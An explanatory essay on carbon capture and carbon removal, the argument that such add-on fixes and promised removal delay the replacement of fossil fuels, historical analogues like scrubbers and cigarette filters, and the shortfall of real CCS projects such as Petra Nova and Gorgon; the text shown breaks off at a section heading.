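# Carbon capture, promised carbon removal and the delay of structural change, with the parallel claim about AI safety fixes

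## How carbon capture and carbon removal work, and the charge that they delay change

Carbon capture and storage (CCS) means separating carbon dioxide (CO2) at a power plant or factory and burying it, so that the plant emits less. Carbon dioxide removal means taking CO2 that is already in the air and storing it, for instance in trees or underground rock. Many governments and companies count on one or both to meet their climate targets. They are relying mostly on future capture and removal, since the CCS projects now running capture less than 0.2% of the world's fossil CO2 emissions, according to a *Q&A* by Gabbatiss (2026) for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Critics charge that these techniques, or just the prospect of them, let the producers and users of coal, oil and gas put off replacing those fuels. Defenders answer that there are few other ways to cut some emissions, such as those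 from cement, and that if people are going to burn gas anyway, it is better to capture the CO2.

### Capture, transport and storage

CO2 from a coal-fired power station leaves the boiler mixed into flue gas, which is mostly nitrogen from the air. CO2 typically makes up 3–15% of flue gas by volume, according to Rubin, Meyer and colleagues in the *Technical Summary* of a 2005 special report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. An operator could in principle pump the whole mixture underground, but compressing and moving the nitrogen would cost too much, so the operator first has to produce a nearly pure stream of CO2.

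The most mature capture method is a chemical wash. The flue gas meets a liquid solvent, usually a solution of monoethanolamine, which absorbs the CO2 and lets the nitrogen pass. The solvent then flows into a second column, where heat drives the CO2 back out, as IEEE's reference page *Carbon capture and storage* describes. Two other methods change the combustion. In pre-combustion capture, the plant converts its fuel into hydrogen and CO2 and burns only the hydrogen. In oxyfuel combustion, it burns the fuel in nearly pure oxygen, which leaves an exhaust of water vapour and CO2 that needs little more than drying. Some factories don't need a separation step because their ordinary process already yields almost pure CO2. Natural gas processing is the main example, and most of today's capture happens there.

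Compressors then squeeze the gas to about 11–14 megapascals, more than a hundred times atmospheric pressure, which makes it dense enough to move cheaply by pipeline. The gas must be dry, because moist CO2 corrodes ordinary pipeline steel. After transport, an operator injects it into porous rock, such as a saline aquifer (a formation full of salty water) or a depleted oil or gas field. The IPCC says that well-chosen and well-managed sites can hold CO2 permanently. About three-quarters of the CO2 captured today goes to enhanced oil recovery, in which the injected gas pushes more oil out of a field and some of the gas stays underground.

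All this takes energy, mainly heat to regenerate the solvent and power to run the compressors. Rubin and colleagues estimated that capture increases the fuel used per unit of electricity by 24–40% for a new coal plant and 11–22% for a new gas plant. These design estimates were made before anyone had fitted capture to a large power station, so they are approximate.

The extra fuel also means that an operator captures more CO2 than it keeps out of the atmosphere. Suppose a coal plant emits 1 tonne of CO2 for a given amount of electricity. With capture, it might burn 30% more coal for the same output and so produce 1.3 tonnes. If it captures 90% of that, it stores 1.17 tonnes and emits 0.13. Its emissions have fallen by 0.87 tonnes, although the operator can truthfully report storing 1.17 tonnes. This calculation excludes emissions further up the supply chain, such as methane leaking from gas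 wells and pipes.

### Why removal is a different thing

CCS on a coal or gas plant can at best stop that plant from adding CO2 to the air. Taking back CO2 that other sources have emitted requires removal, which starts with carbon from the atmosphere.

One method is bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants absorb CO2 as they grow, a power station burns them, and the operator buries the resulting CO2 using the same equipment a coal plant would use. This counts as removal only if growers harvest the plants no faster than the land can sustain. Direct air capture uses machines to extract CO2 from the air, where its concentration is about 0.04%, at least seventy times more dilute than in flue gas. New and regrown forests also remove CO2, but fire or logging can release the carbon again.

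The vocabulary does not always keep these apart. Wilson (2026), in *What is Carbon Capture and Storage (CCS)?*, defines CCS as capture "from exhaust gases or the atmosphere", which covers both. For the question of delay the difference matters a good deal. A capture unit has to be running when the fuel burns. Removal can come decades after the emission, so a planner can let a tonne go up today and enter its removal in the accounts for 2060. (CCS can become a promise too, when a company builds a plant now and says it will add the capture unit later.)

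Nearly all carbon removal so far comes from forests. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* estimates that new and regrown forests offset around half of the 3.8 billion tonnes a year that permanent deforestation emits. Newer methods, including BECCS and direct air capture, offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions, or roughly two million tonnes.

### Carbon budgets, net zero and overshoot

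Warming from CO2 rises almost in proportion to the total amount people have emitted. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a median estimate of 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. A temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget, the total CO2 that the world can still emit for a given chance of staying under the limit. For an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, Forster and colleagues put the budget at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. The Global Carbon Project's estimate in November 2026 was higher, at 150 billion tonnes, even though most of another year's emissions had gone by, so the methods must differ. Neither estimate is precise. Success or failure in cutting methane and other gases could move Forster and colleagues' figure by about 200 billion tonnes either way. At annual emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes, the world would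 use up either central estimate in less than four years.

CO2-driven warming follows the running total of net emissions, so it roughly stops only when that total stops growing. This happens at net zero, when removal balances the remaining emissions. The emissions that a plan expects to remain at that point are called its residual emissions.

Suppose the carbon budget is 120 units and the world emits 10 units a year. If emissions fall in a straight line to 2 units a year over twenty years, they total 120 units and use up the budget. The 2 units a year still emitted are residual emissions, perhaps from cement kilns. From then on, removing 2 units a year cancels them and keeps the world at net zero.

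If everyone waits five years before starting the same decline, the world emits an extra 50 units, for a total of 170 by the time it reaches net zero. Exceeding the budget in this way is called overshoot. To get back within the budget, removal has to exceed the residual emissions. Removing 3 units a year reduces the excess by 1 unit a year, so eliminating it takes fifty years. If removal delivers only half of what the planners expected, 1.5 units a year, it does not cover the residual emissions, and the excess keeps growing.

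The example favours removal in one respect, because it assumes that removing a tonne exactly reverses the effect of emitting one. Forster and colleagues consider this a fair approximation for small overshoots, but in some model studies it is less accurate for large ones.

It also takes the 2 residual units as given, but in practice somebody has to decide which emissions are too hard to eliminate. Markusson, Buck and colleagues, in *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, describe a study of Swiss policy which found that the category was flexible and that policymakers said little about this. A generous definition of "residual" lets emitters meet a net-zero target on paper while cutting less.

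### Carbon lock-in

A five-year wait matters more because energy systems mostly turn over slowly, for a reason usually called carbon lock-in. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argued that industrial economies had settled into fossil fuels because technologies and institutions had developed together, each making the other harder to replace, but called the condition persistent, not permanent. Seto, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Lock-In*, add habits to equipment and institutions, and describe how the three reinforce one another. A coal plant can run for more than fifty years. Pipelines and refineries are worth little once the fuel stops flowing, so their owners have reason to favour policies that keep it flowing. Street layouts and housing determine how far people drive. *Carbon Lock-In* estimates that every 6 gigawatts or so of new coal capacity commits the world to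 about another billion tonnes of CO2. CCS fits this system unusually well. Rubin and colleagues list its compatibility with existing energy infrastructure among the reasons for interest in it, and the same compatibility worries critics.

### The delay argument in four steps

Researchers discuss the worry under the names "moral hazard" and "mitigation deterrence", and the title that Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023) gave their review of it, *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?*, is still an open question. Part of the difficulty is that people on both sides often argue about one piece of the charge as if it were the whole. Three terms help in setting it out. The incumbent is the established technology together with the firms and states that depend on it. An add-on fix reduces the harm a system does while leaving the system in place. Structural change replaces or shrinks the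 system. The full argument then runs:

1. An add-on fix, or the promise of one, helps the incumbent continue.
2. This displaces structural change that would have happened.
3. The fix delivers less than planners credit it with.
4. The lost time cannot be recovered.

Both sides nearly agree on step 1. De Coninck, a researcher who has written for the IPCC on CCS, points out that the panel's government-approved 2022 summary for policymakers mentions CCS in connection with prolonging the lifetime of fossil fuels and preventing stranded assets, meaning plants and reserves that lose their value early. The Zero Emissions Platform, a European group that promotes CCS, also accepts in its *Briefing IPCC report* that the technology could extend the use of fossil fuels. Plant finances, permits and policy texts are the relevant evidence for this step. But a coal plant that runs longer and buries its CO2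 has not yet harmed the climate. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions* that removal could either perpetuate fossil fuel use or bring net zero sooner, depending on how governments design the policy.

Step 2 is hard to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the fix or the promise of it. If the plant would have run anyway without capture, adding capture is a gain. Nobody can observe that alternative, so researchers study it indirectly, and different methods give different results. An article in The Conversation by one of the researchers behind a review of this literature summarises the results by method. Computer models of the energy economy tend to replace some emission cuts with removal when removal is available. Studies that ask members of the public or policymakers about their choices give the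 least support to the idea that removal deters emission cuts, and a few suggest the opposite. Studies of economic interests and political power give the strongest support to the claim of delay, but most of them are theoretical. Because the results vary by method, a confident verdict based on only one deserves caution.

Step 3 is easier to check, at least for equipment that exists, because capture rates, cancelled projects and storage records provide evidence. For removal planned for the 2050s, the only evidence is how fast comparable technologies have grown.

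But a fix that underperforms raises total emissions only if the cuts forgone because of it exceed the tonnes it captures or removes. Suppose planners count on a fix for 50 units and it delivers 20. If they gave up 50 units of emission cuts in exchange, total emissions end up 30 units higher than without the fix. If they gave up only 10, emissions end up 10 units lower. A critic therefore needs evidence on steps 2 and 3 together. Showing that removal displaced some cuts is not enough, since a fix that worked in full could replace them tonne for tonne.

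Step 4 is that the shortfall causes lasting damage. If governments could make up the missing cuts later by moving faster, the delay would be expensive but reparable. The evidence against this is that the remaining carbon budget is small, large overshoots can be reversed only imperfectly, and owners expect their power stations to run for decades. The argument that CCS leaves the climate worse off depends on all four steps, but a critic can object to its cost or to dirty coal mining without relying on any of them.

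### Device, promise and intent

Some people who make this charge mean that carbon capture itself prolongs the fossil fuel industry. Around the 2000s, much of the interest in CCS was in keeping coal plants open with lower emissions, and the later UN agreement to phase down "unabated" coal power leaves room for coal plants with capture. Lina Lefstad, an ecological economist at Lund University whom Gabbatiss interviewed, doubts that the industry gains as much as critics imply, because if it did, large-scale CCS would probably exist by now. That is a reasonable objection to this version of the charge.

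The small number of projects built so far is a much weaker objection to the claim that the promise of removal itself causes delay. The opinion piece *Beyond ‘doing both’* argues that the expectation of future removal can be enough to delay emission cuts, before anyone has invested much. On that view, a government can relax its near-term targets because it expects to use machines that nobody has built. The piece also calls removal crucial to climate policy and does not argue for abandoning it.

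The most accusatory version of the charge is that incumbents deliberately use the promise to protect their business. Proving this requires lobbying records, internal documents or testimony about motive, which the other two versions don't need. Markusson and colleagues say delay can be "intentional or emergent". They cite a study of Denmark, where various people and organisations promoted biochar (charcoal that farmers add to soil to store carbon) and together eased the pressure on intensive livestock farming, without necessarily meaning to. Even a memo proving that a company intended delay would not show that emissions ended up higher than they would otherwise have been.

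## Innovations that keep an established technology in use

Coal plants and petrol cars had already caused several pollution problems before anyone proposed to capture their CO2. Engineers found equipment that removed the pollutant, owners fitted it, and the plants and cars stayed in use. Those older cases are mostly over, so they are a useful check on step 1 of the delay argument, the claim that an add-on fix helps an established technology stay in use.

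An innovation prolongs an incumbent if it passes a test with three parts:

1. It lowers a harm or improves performance.
2. It fits the existing system, so owners can adopt it without replacing their main equipment.
3. The system lasts longer than it would have without it.

Part 3 is hard to check because it depends on what would have happened without the innovation. The answer also depends on what counts as the system. A filter might keep one power station open for an extra ten years while the coal industry shrinks just as fast as before. An innovation can meet the test whatever the motive behind it, and whether or not the longer life is a bad thing.

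### End-of-pipe equipment

Engineers call a measure "end-of-pipe" when it treats what comes out of a process without changing the process itself. The term describes where the equipment sits, not whether it keeps the technology in use. A filter on a factory that will close next year anyway is end-of-pipe but doesn't extend the factory's life, while a more efficient engine can prolong the use of petrol cars without being end-of-pipe.

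Such equipment has been the usual response to pollution. Foray and Grubler (1996) wrote that environmental policy had largely forced the spread of incremental, end-of-pipe clean-up technologies. Unruh (2002) distinguished between treating a system's emissions, changing some of its components, and replacing the system. He argued that industrial countries may need a push from outside to escape carbon lock-in. If he is right, a locked-in industry will produce incremental fixes by default, so their popularity is weak evidence of their merit.

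### The technological fix

The idea of a technological fix is broader. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) asked whether technology could get round social problems without first changing people's attitudes. He directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre that grew out of the atomic bomb project. He reasoned that a social problem exists because many people behave in a harmful way, and that solving it means persuading all of them, whereas a technical project needs far fewer decisions. Carmakers can build a car that protects drunk drivers in a crash more quickly than anyone can persuade people to drive sober. Reactors can desalt seawater for California so that people there don't have to give up their green lawns.

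In these examples people's behaviour stays the same, but the technology can change completely. Weinberg hoped that cheap nuclear power would run cars on electricity and reduce the world's dependence on crude oil. That would have been both a technological fix in his sense and a structural change in the energy system. So "it's only a technological fix" is a poor objection to carbon capture, since the same could be said of replacing coal with solar panels without asking anyone to use less electricity.

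Weinberg conceded in his speech that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. He also said that technology would never replace social engineering, though Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, reads him as hinting that engineers could eventually supplant social scientists. His main defence was that fixes "buy time" for slower social change, whereas the delay argument holds that they lose time. The extra time helps only if people use it to make the slower change, and Weinberg gave little reason to expect that they would. He was also too optimistic about the fixes. He expected huge nuclear desalting plants on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, but hardly any exist today.

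In a 2008 article in *Nature*, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for judging in advance which problems suit a technological fix. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* presents the rules as a guide for technology policymakers. The first is that the technology should itself contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution. The second is that people should be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. The third is that research should build on an existing standardised technical core. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* recounts their main contrast, between vaccinating children and teaching them to read. A vaccine works in much the same way in any clinic, while a reading method depends heavily on the teacher and the child.

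Sarewitz and Nelson thought that capturing CO2 from the air satisfied the rules, because the machines act directly on the concentration of CO2 and their operators can count the tonnes. That is a reasonable argument about whether the machines would work, but it leaves out what governments might stop doing in the meantime. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz propose using the rules to screen technologies within a wider process of choosing them, which seems about right.

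### The sailing ship effect and its critics

Steamships took decades to displace sail. They made up about 17% of Britain's registered merchant tonnage in 1869 and passed half only in 1883. Sailing ships improved a good deal in the same period. Iron hulls gave them more room for cargo, machinery for handling the rigging let them sail with smaller crews, and their owners moved into bulk trades such as grain and coal, where low cost mattered more than speed. S. C. Gilfillan in 1935 and Nathan Rosenberg in 1972 interpreted such improvements as a response to competition from steam. Later writers named this the sailing ship effect and applied the idea to many other industries.

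The effect is a claim about what causes an improvement, while part 3 of the test is about what the improvement does, and either can hold without the other. An old technology might improve because a regulator demanded it, even though it had no rival, and last longer as a result. Or its makers might improve it rapidly in response to a rival and still lose.

Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined in detail two supposedly model cases of the sailing ship effect and found it in neither. He argued that people who know the history only superficially can easily misread long periods of technological replacement, and that the effect is probably rare if it occurs at all. Sick, Nienaber and colleagues (2016), in *The legend about sailing ship effects*, identify the cases as sailing ships and the alkali industry and draw two objections from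 his work. The first is that the historical evidence allows other interpretations. The second is that it would be irrational for a company to invest heavily in a declining technology, so it is doubtful that companies meant to.

The objection about evidence is the stronger one. Widely used technologies tend to keep improving, and some advances help both competitors, as iron hulls did. To demonstrate the effect, a historian has to show that improvement sped up after the threat appeared and because of it.

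Economists still disagree about whether this happened with sailing ships. Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, found that sailing ships modernised before steam was an effective competitor, which would rule out the effect in the case it is named after. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?*, ran new statistics on the same contest and found that the effect did occur.

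*Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time* (Damásio and Mendonça, 2022) compares growth in the average size of British sailing ships and steamships from 1865 to 1914. Damásio and Mendonça found no influence in either direction with a standard linear model. They then sorted each year's growth into five bands, from very slow to very fast, and estimated how one year's bands changed the odds for the next. In this model, earlier changes in steam helped to predict changes in sail, and they concluded that sail followed steam but not the reverse. The claim that steam did not follow sail looks doubtful, because the estimate for sail's influence on steam was the larger of the two (7.07 against 5.47), although it was less precise and not statistically significant. Fifty years of data spread over five bands can't support a firm conclusion. Even a solid result would show only that ship sizes changed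 in sequence, not that shipbuilders were responding to a threat.

Sick and colleagues give a better answer to Howells's point about irrationality. They point out that a carmaker already has factories, suppliers, trained staff and customers who trust the old product. Improving that product can earn more than switching to one with none of these advantages, even if the whole industry would be better off switching.

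The evidence is better for some later cases than for the ships. Pearson's *Path dependence & path creation* describes the gas mantle, a fabric sleeve that glows when a gas flame heats it. It gave the same light with about a quarter of the gas. Early mantles were fragile and expensive, and some gas engineers feared that efficient lamps would reduce gas sales. Once electric light became cheaper, British gas companies joined forces in 1901 to fight the holder of the mantle patent in court, and won. Mantles then spread widely, and electric light became competitive with gas only around 1920. A chemist outside the gas companies had already invented the mantle before competition from electric light seems to have caused its adoption. Gas lighting probably lasted longer as a result.

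Car engines are a weaker case. Sick and colleagues counted 62,422 patent families (groups of patents on the same invention) on car propulsion from 1985 to 2012. The combustion engine's share fell from more than 90% in 1985 to about 60% ten years later, as carmakers looked into electric cars and California began to require zero-emission vehicles. It then stayed at 60–70% until 2008, while the share for battery cars dropped to about 20%. Sick and colleagues call this a temporary sailing ship effect. They concede that they can't easily separate it from the effects of regulation and fuel prices, and that growing work on hybrids may explain part of the drop in battery patents. Patents also measure inventive effort, so they can't show how long the combustion engine would have lasted without this effect.

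Pearson concludes that some firms do respond when a new technology threatens theirs, and that this deserves more study. This is far short of a general law, but it is enough for the delay argument, which requires only that some fixes keep some established technologies in use longer.

### Hybrids and bridges

A hybrid combines parts of the old technology with parts of its rival. It usually keeps the old technology in use for a while longer, but a company can also learn from the hybrid how to move away from the old technology.

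The best evidence comes from carburettors, which mixed fuel and air in car engines until electronic fuel injection replaced them. Pearson summarises a study by Nathan Furr and Daniel Snow, who followed about 700 car models a year from 1978 to 1992. Carburettors suddenly performed better once fuel injection threatened to replace them. Part of the improvement was an illusion of the kind Howells warned about, because manufacturers withdrew carburettors from the less efficient kinds of car, which raised the average for the remaining ones. The rest came from real engineering effort and from hybrids that added components from the new systems to a carburettor. No carburettor maker moved straight to fuel injection, and the only ones to survive the change had built hybrids first.

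More capable companies may have been more likely both to build hybrids and to survive the transition, so the hybrids need not have been what saved them. Even if hybrids did help companies survive, they may not have sped up the change. Hybrids taught manufacturers about fuel injection but also delayed its adoption for a time. *Blocking and Bridging*, a modelling paper on hybrids, considers their use both to resist a transition and to prepare for one, and finds that early introduction is essential to either. An early launch therefore doesn't show which of the two a company is pursuing.

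### Scrubbers, converters, filters and hybrid cars

**Sulphur scrubbers** wash a coal plant's flue gas with a limestone slurry, which reacts with sulphur dioxide, a main cause of acid rain, and typically removes more than 90% of it. Britain provides a rough natural comparison for part 3 of the test. Under a European Union directive, the owner of a large coal plant could either meet limits on sulphur dioxide and other pollutants from 2008 or run the plant for a limited number of hours and close it by the end of 2015. The owners of Kingsnorth and Didcot A chose to close them, and both stations had shut by early 2013. Ratcliffe-on-Soar, which had scrubbers, ran until September 2024. Companies presumably put scrubbers on the stations they most wanted to keep, so the eleven-year gap exaggerates the effect. Still, a station that couldn't meet the limits had to close, and scrubbers were the main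 way to meet them while burning ordinary coal.

Ratcliffe power station's extra years of operation did little harm through acid rain but more harm to the climate. Scrubbers use some of the station's power, and their limestone reaction gives off CO2, so each unit of electricity caused slightly more warming than before they were fitted. The extra years probably also raised total emissions, because almost any likely replacement for the station would have emitted less.

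**Catalytic converters** reached most new American cars with the 1975 models. The exhaust passes over metals such as platinum, which turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into CO2 and water. Later versions also break down nitrogen oxides. New cars now emit only a few per cent as much of these pollutants as 1960s cars did, although better engine controls and cleaner fuel also contributed. Lead ruins the catalyst, so converters also helped to get lead out of petrol.

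It is less clear that catalytic converters kept petrol cars in use for longer. California's Senate did pass a bill in 1969 to ban petrol-engined cars from 1975, but it failed in the Assembly. The battery and steam cars of the time were poor substitutes, and Honda met the 1975 federal standards with a redesigned petrol engine and no converter. Without converters, the result would most likely have been weaker standards or different petrol engines. If so, the converter fails part 3, and its effect on city air was almost entirely beneficial. It did not reduce the car's CO2 emissions, but it probably didn't add to them by prolonging the use of petrol cars.

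**Cigarette filters** may have made an established product more harmful. Manufacturers promoted them heavily in the 1950s, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and filter cigarettes went from about 1% of American sales in 1950 to about half in 1960. Later filters had tiny ventilation holes, which greatly reduced the tar measured by smoking machines. But smokers took deeper or more frequent puffs and covered the holes with their fingers or lips, which made up for much of the difference. In 2014 the US Surgeon General concluded that changes in cigarette design since the 1950s had increased smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer, and named ventilated filters as a possible reason.

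The filter arguably fails part 1, because the harm it was supposed to reduce didn't fall. It may still have prolonged smoking by reassuring people who would otherwise have quit. Nobody knows how many people kept smoking for this reason, but each extra year they smoked was a loss, because the filter brought no real reduction in harm. Any prolonging came from the reassurance, which makes the filter the closest of these cases to the worry about promised carbon removal.

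**Hybrid cars** reduce a harm because they burn less petrol per kilometre. Whether they keep petrol engines in use for longer depends partly on their design. In a parallel hybrid, the engine drives the wheels alongside an electric motor, while in a serial hybrid it only generates electricity. Sick and colleagues suggest that parallel hybrids could count as old technology and serial ones as new, but they couldn't separate the two in their data, so they counted all hybrids as new.

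Whether an extension is bad depends on what the buyer would have driven instead. Suppose a petrol car causes 100 units of emissions a year, a hybrid 70 and a battery car 30, counting the electricity. A hybrid buyer who would otherwise have chosen petrol saves 30 units a year, and one who would otherwise have chosen a battery car adds 40. Hybrids reduce emissions as long as fewer than three in seven of their buyers would have chosen a battery car. This condition was easy to meet when Toyota launched the Prius in 1997, because hardly any battery cars were on sale. It gets harder to meet as battery cars improve. In 2016 Sick and colleagues expected electric cars to reach only minor market shares in the coming decades, so they favoured continuing to improve the combustion engine. By 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric, counting plug-in hybrids. Hybrids were clearly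 worth having in 1997, but they can now delay the switch to battery cars.

### When a longer life does harm

The verdicts differ mainly because the fixes removed different shares of the harm. Suppose a system causes harm *h* a year and would have run for another *T* years without the fix. The fix removes a share *r* of the harm and adds *E* years to the system's life. Over the first *T* years it prevents *r* × *h* × *T* of harm. In each extra year the system still causes (1 − *r*) × *h*, where a replacement would have caused some smaller amount *a*. The fix does more harm than good if

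*E* × [(1 − *r*) × *h* − *a*] > *r* × *h* × *T*.

Suppose a coal plant has ten years left before a source that emits nothing replaces it, and a capture unit cuts the plant's emissions by 87%. Over those ten years the unit saves 8.7 years' worth of the old emissions, and each extra year of operation adds back 0.13 years' worth. The plant would have to run for about 67 extra years to cancel the saving. If the unit cuts emissions by only 43%, about seven and a half extra years are enough. If the plant was about to close anyway, the unit prevents no emissions, and everything the plant emits by staying open is an addition.

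If a fix removes the whole harm, *r* equals 1 and the left side can't be positive, however many years the fix adds to the technology's life. Keeping an established technology in use is therefore not a fault in itself, and a complete fix removes that harm as a reason to replace it. Other reasons may remain, such as the dust and leaking methane from the mine that supplies a coal plant.

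## What carbon capture was promised to do and what it has done

In 2008 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mainly rich countries on energy policy, set out a scenario in which the world halves its CO2 emissions by 2050. ProPublica's *False Promises* reports that countries in this scenario would be burying about 1.6 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by 2025. According to Gabbatiss, who used the IEA's database, the actual figure in February 2026 was 62.5 million tonnes a year from 75 projects. That is 4% of the amount in the scenario. Roughly 45 million of those tonnes went to enhanced oil recovery, and without them the share falls to about 1%.

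This gap supports step 3 of the delay argument, that the fix delivers less than planners assume. It also counts against step 1, that the fix helps fossil fuels continue, because equipment that hardly anyone installed can't have kept many power stations open.

### Targets and totals

In July 2008 the leaders of the G8, a group of large industrial economies, backed the launch of 20 large carbon capture demonstration projects by 2010, with broad use to begin by 2020. University of Toronto's *Climate Change*, an assessment of how well G8 members kept their promises, gave six of the nine members full marks for this commitment. Yet the IEA's *Carbon Capture and Storage 2010* (2010) found that the target "remains a challenge". The IEA and its partners then expected government commitments to produce between 19 and 43 large projects by 2020. European leaders had called for up to 12 to be running by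 2015, as the Zero Emissions Platform had recommended.

The IEA's 2009 *Technology Roadmap* envisaged 100 carbon capture projects by 2020, including 38 at power stations that would capture 130 million tonnes of CO2 a year. In 2020, only two large coal units had carbon capture, Boundary Dam in Canada and Petra Nova in Texas. Their combined design capacity was about 2.5 million tonnes a year, and Petra Nova stopped capturing that May. Seven coal plants capture CO2 today, five of them in China and none in Europe.

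The agency has since lowered its expectations for power stations. The 2009 roadmap had 1,140 gigawatts running with capture in 2050. Gabbatiss puts the figure at about 400 gigawatts in the agency's 2021 net-zero scenario and about 240 in the 2025 version. Net zero is a stricter goal than halving emissions, but the number fell because capture spread slowly while wind and solar power became much cheaper.

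An IEA spokesperson told ProPublica that the agency's scenarios explore what different choices would lead to and do not predict how much of a technology anyone will build. That is a fair defence of the 1.6 billion tonnes, but a weaker one of the G8 and European targets, which governments had adopted intending to meet them. It also doesn't refute step 3, because a government that plans its emission cuts around such a scenario is relying on the capture in it, whether or not anyone called it a forecast.

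The best count of the CO₂ that operators have buried is Gao and Krevor (2025), *The London Register of Subsurface CO₂ Storage*, which was published with an independent check of the data. The total from 1996 to 2024 is 383 million tonnes, less than four days of the world's current fossil emissions. A footnote in Clarke (2025), *383 million tonnes of CO2 permanently stored underground, a new report shows*, states that the total includes CO₂ used for oil recovery. Imperial College London's announcement, *First complete record of global underground CO₂ storage gives hope during COP30* (Li and Levey), describes the stored CO₂ as "removed from the atmosphere". That is mostly wrong, because most of it came from gas processing and other industrial sources and had never been in the air.

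Samuel Krevor, who directs the register and holds a fellowship that Shell partly funds, concludes from it that CCS works and that growth is on track for the billion tonnes or more a year that climate plans need by 2050. The first conclusion seems right for injection and storage, which operators have done for almost thirty years, burying 45.2 million tonnes in 2023. The register's average growth rate of 9.2% a year doesn't support the second. At that rate, annual storage would pass a billion tonnes around 2058. Getting there by 2050 would take growth of about 12% a year from the 2023 level, which is possible but faster than the average so far.

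Forecasts for the next few years are more ambitious. The Global CCS Institute, which promotes the technology, expects capture capacity in 2030 to be five times that of 2025, according to the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*. Gabbatiss counts 94 million tonnes a year of capacity under construction and another 1,280 million in planning. To meet the institute's forecast, developers would have to complete everything under construction and about an eighth of what is in planning. Completing even that eighth by 2030 may be difficult, because most of the planned projects have no final investment decision.

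### Five projects

The IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2008* listed 20 proposals for full-scale power stations with carbon capture, most due to start between 2010 and 2016. Only SaskPower's proposal, in Saskatchewan, led to capture at anything near full scale, and that was on a unit about a third of the proposed size.

American government funding has a similar record. The US Government Accountability Office (2021), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed eight coal projects that the Department of Energy had selected from 2009 onwards. The department spent nearly $684 million on them, but developers completed only one, Petra Nova. The table compares it with three other well-known coal projects and one gas project.

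| Project | Plan | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureGen, Illinois | A new 275-megawatt coal plant with capture, later a refit of an old plant | The government ended funding before construction | About $200 million of federal money on the refit plan |
| Kemper, Mississippi | A new coal plant capturing about 65% of its CO2 | The plant burns natural gas and captures nothing | About $7.5 billion, against an early estimate of under $3 billion |
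| Petra Nova, Texas | About 1.5 million tonnes a year from part of one coal unit | 1.2 million tonnes a year in 2017–2019, then a three-year shutdown and a restart | About $1 billion |
| Boundary Dam 3, Saskatchewan | About 1 million tonnes a year from a rebuilt coal unit | About 0.65 million tonnes a year since 2014 | C$1.35 billion |
| Gorgon, Western Australia | 129 million tonnes over the life of a gas project | 2.7 million tonnes in its best year | More than A$3 billion |

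**FutureGen** began in 2003 as a plan for a plant that would turn coal into hydrogen and electricity and emit almost nothing. The Department of Energy restructured it in 2008, dropped the hydrogen and chose to refit an existing station to burn coal in nearly pure oxygen. It later stopped funding the refit as well, and the project stored no CO2 in its twelve years.

At its Kemper plant, Mississippi Power tried to turn lignite, a low-grade coal, into gas and remove most of the carbon before burning it. Capturing 65% of the carbon would have cut the plant's emissions to roughly those of an ordinary gas plant. The gasifiers never ran reliably, and in 2017, after the cost had more than doubled, the company gave up on coal and ran the station on natural gas, leaving customers with a gas plant that had cost far more than an ordinary one.

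**Petra Nova** is the best documented of the five because its owners filed a final report with the Department of Energy, Petra Nova Parish Holdings' *W.A. Parish Post-Combustion CO2 Capture and Sequestration Demonstration Project* (2020). NRG, the power company behind the project, first proposed fitting the coal plant with a capture unit a quarter of the eventual size. It concluded from its models that so little CO2 would not bring up a meaningful amount of oil from the field at the end of the pipeline, so it enlarged the unit to meet the field's needs.

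The Petra Nova capture unit could reach its daily target in any weather, but it ran less of the time than its owners had planned. Over three years it captured 69% of what it would have at full capacity, compared with the planned 85%. The causes included Hurricane Harvey and faults in the capture unit, the coal unit, the pipeline and the oil field. NRG shut the capture unit in May 2020 because of low oil prices and mechanical problems, and later sold its half share to its Japanese partner, JX Nippon, for $3.6 million. JX Nippon restarted the unit in September 2023, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *JX Nippon restarts Petra Nova carbon capture plant in Texas* (2023). NRG's *Petra Nova Carbon Capture Facility* describes the unit as fully operating at design capacity since then.

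**Boundary Dam** has run for longer. SaskPower, the provincial power company, rebuilt the coal unit to capture 90% of its CO2 (The Boilermaker Reporter, *SaskPower to capture 90% of Unit 3 CO2 at Boundary Dam plant*). In its best twelve months, which ended in August 2024, the unit captured 900,967 tonnes. That is 90% of the planned tonnage, so the equipment can come close to its design. In 2025 it captured 721,239 tonnes, according to SaskPower's *BD3 Status Update* (2026). It captured 232,809 tonnes in the first quarter of 2026 but only 113,054 in the second, mainly because of planned maintenance.

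The **Gorgon** gas field off Western Australia contains a lot of CO2, which Chevron has to separate before it can sell the gas. The state approved the project on condition that Chevron inject at least 80% of that CO2 underground. Exports began in 2016, but injection didn't start until 2019, and problems with the wells that relieve underground pressure have limited it since. Gorgon injected 2.7 million tonnes in 2019, the best year of any dedicated storage project according to ProPublica. Even at that rate, it would take 48 years to reach the planned total. Chevron has had to buy carbon offsets to cover part of the shortfall.

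Gorgon shows more clearly than the coal projects how step 1 can work. A promise to bury the CO2 was part of the case for a new gas development, and the project produced gas for three years before it buried any CO2. No one can know whether the state would have refused the project without that promise.

### What a capture rate measures

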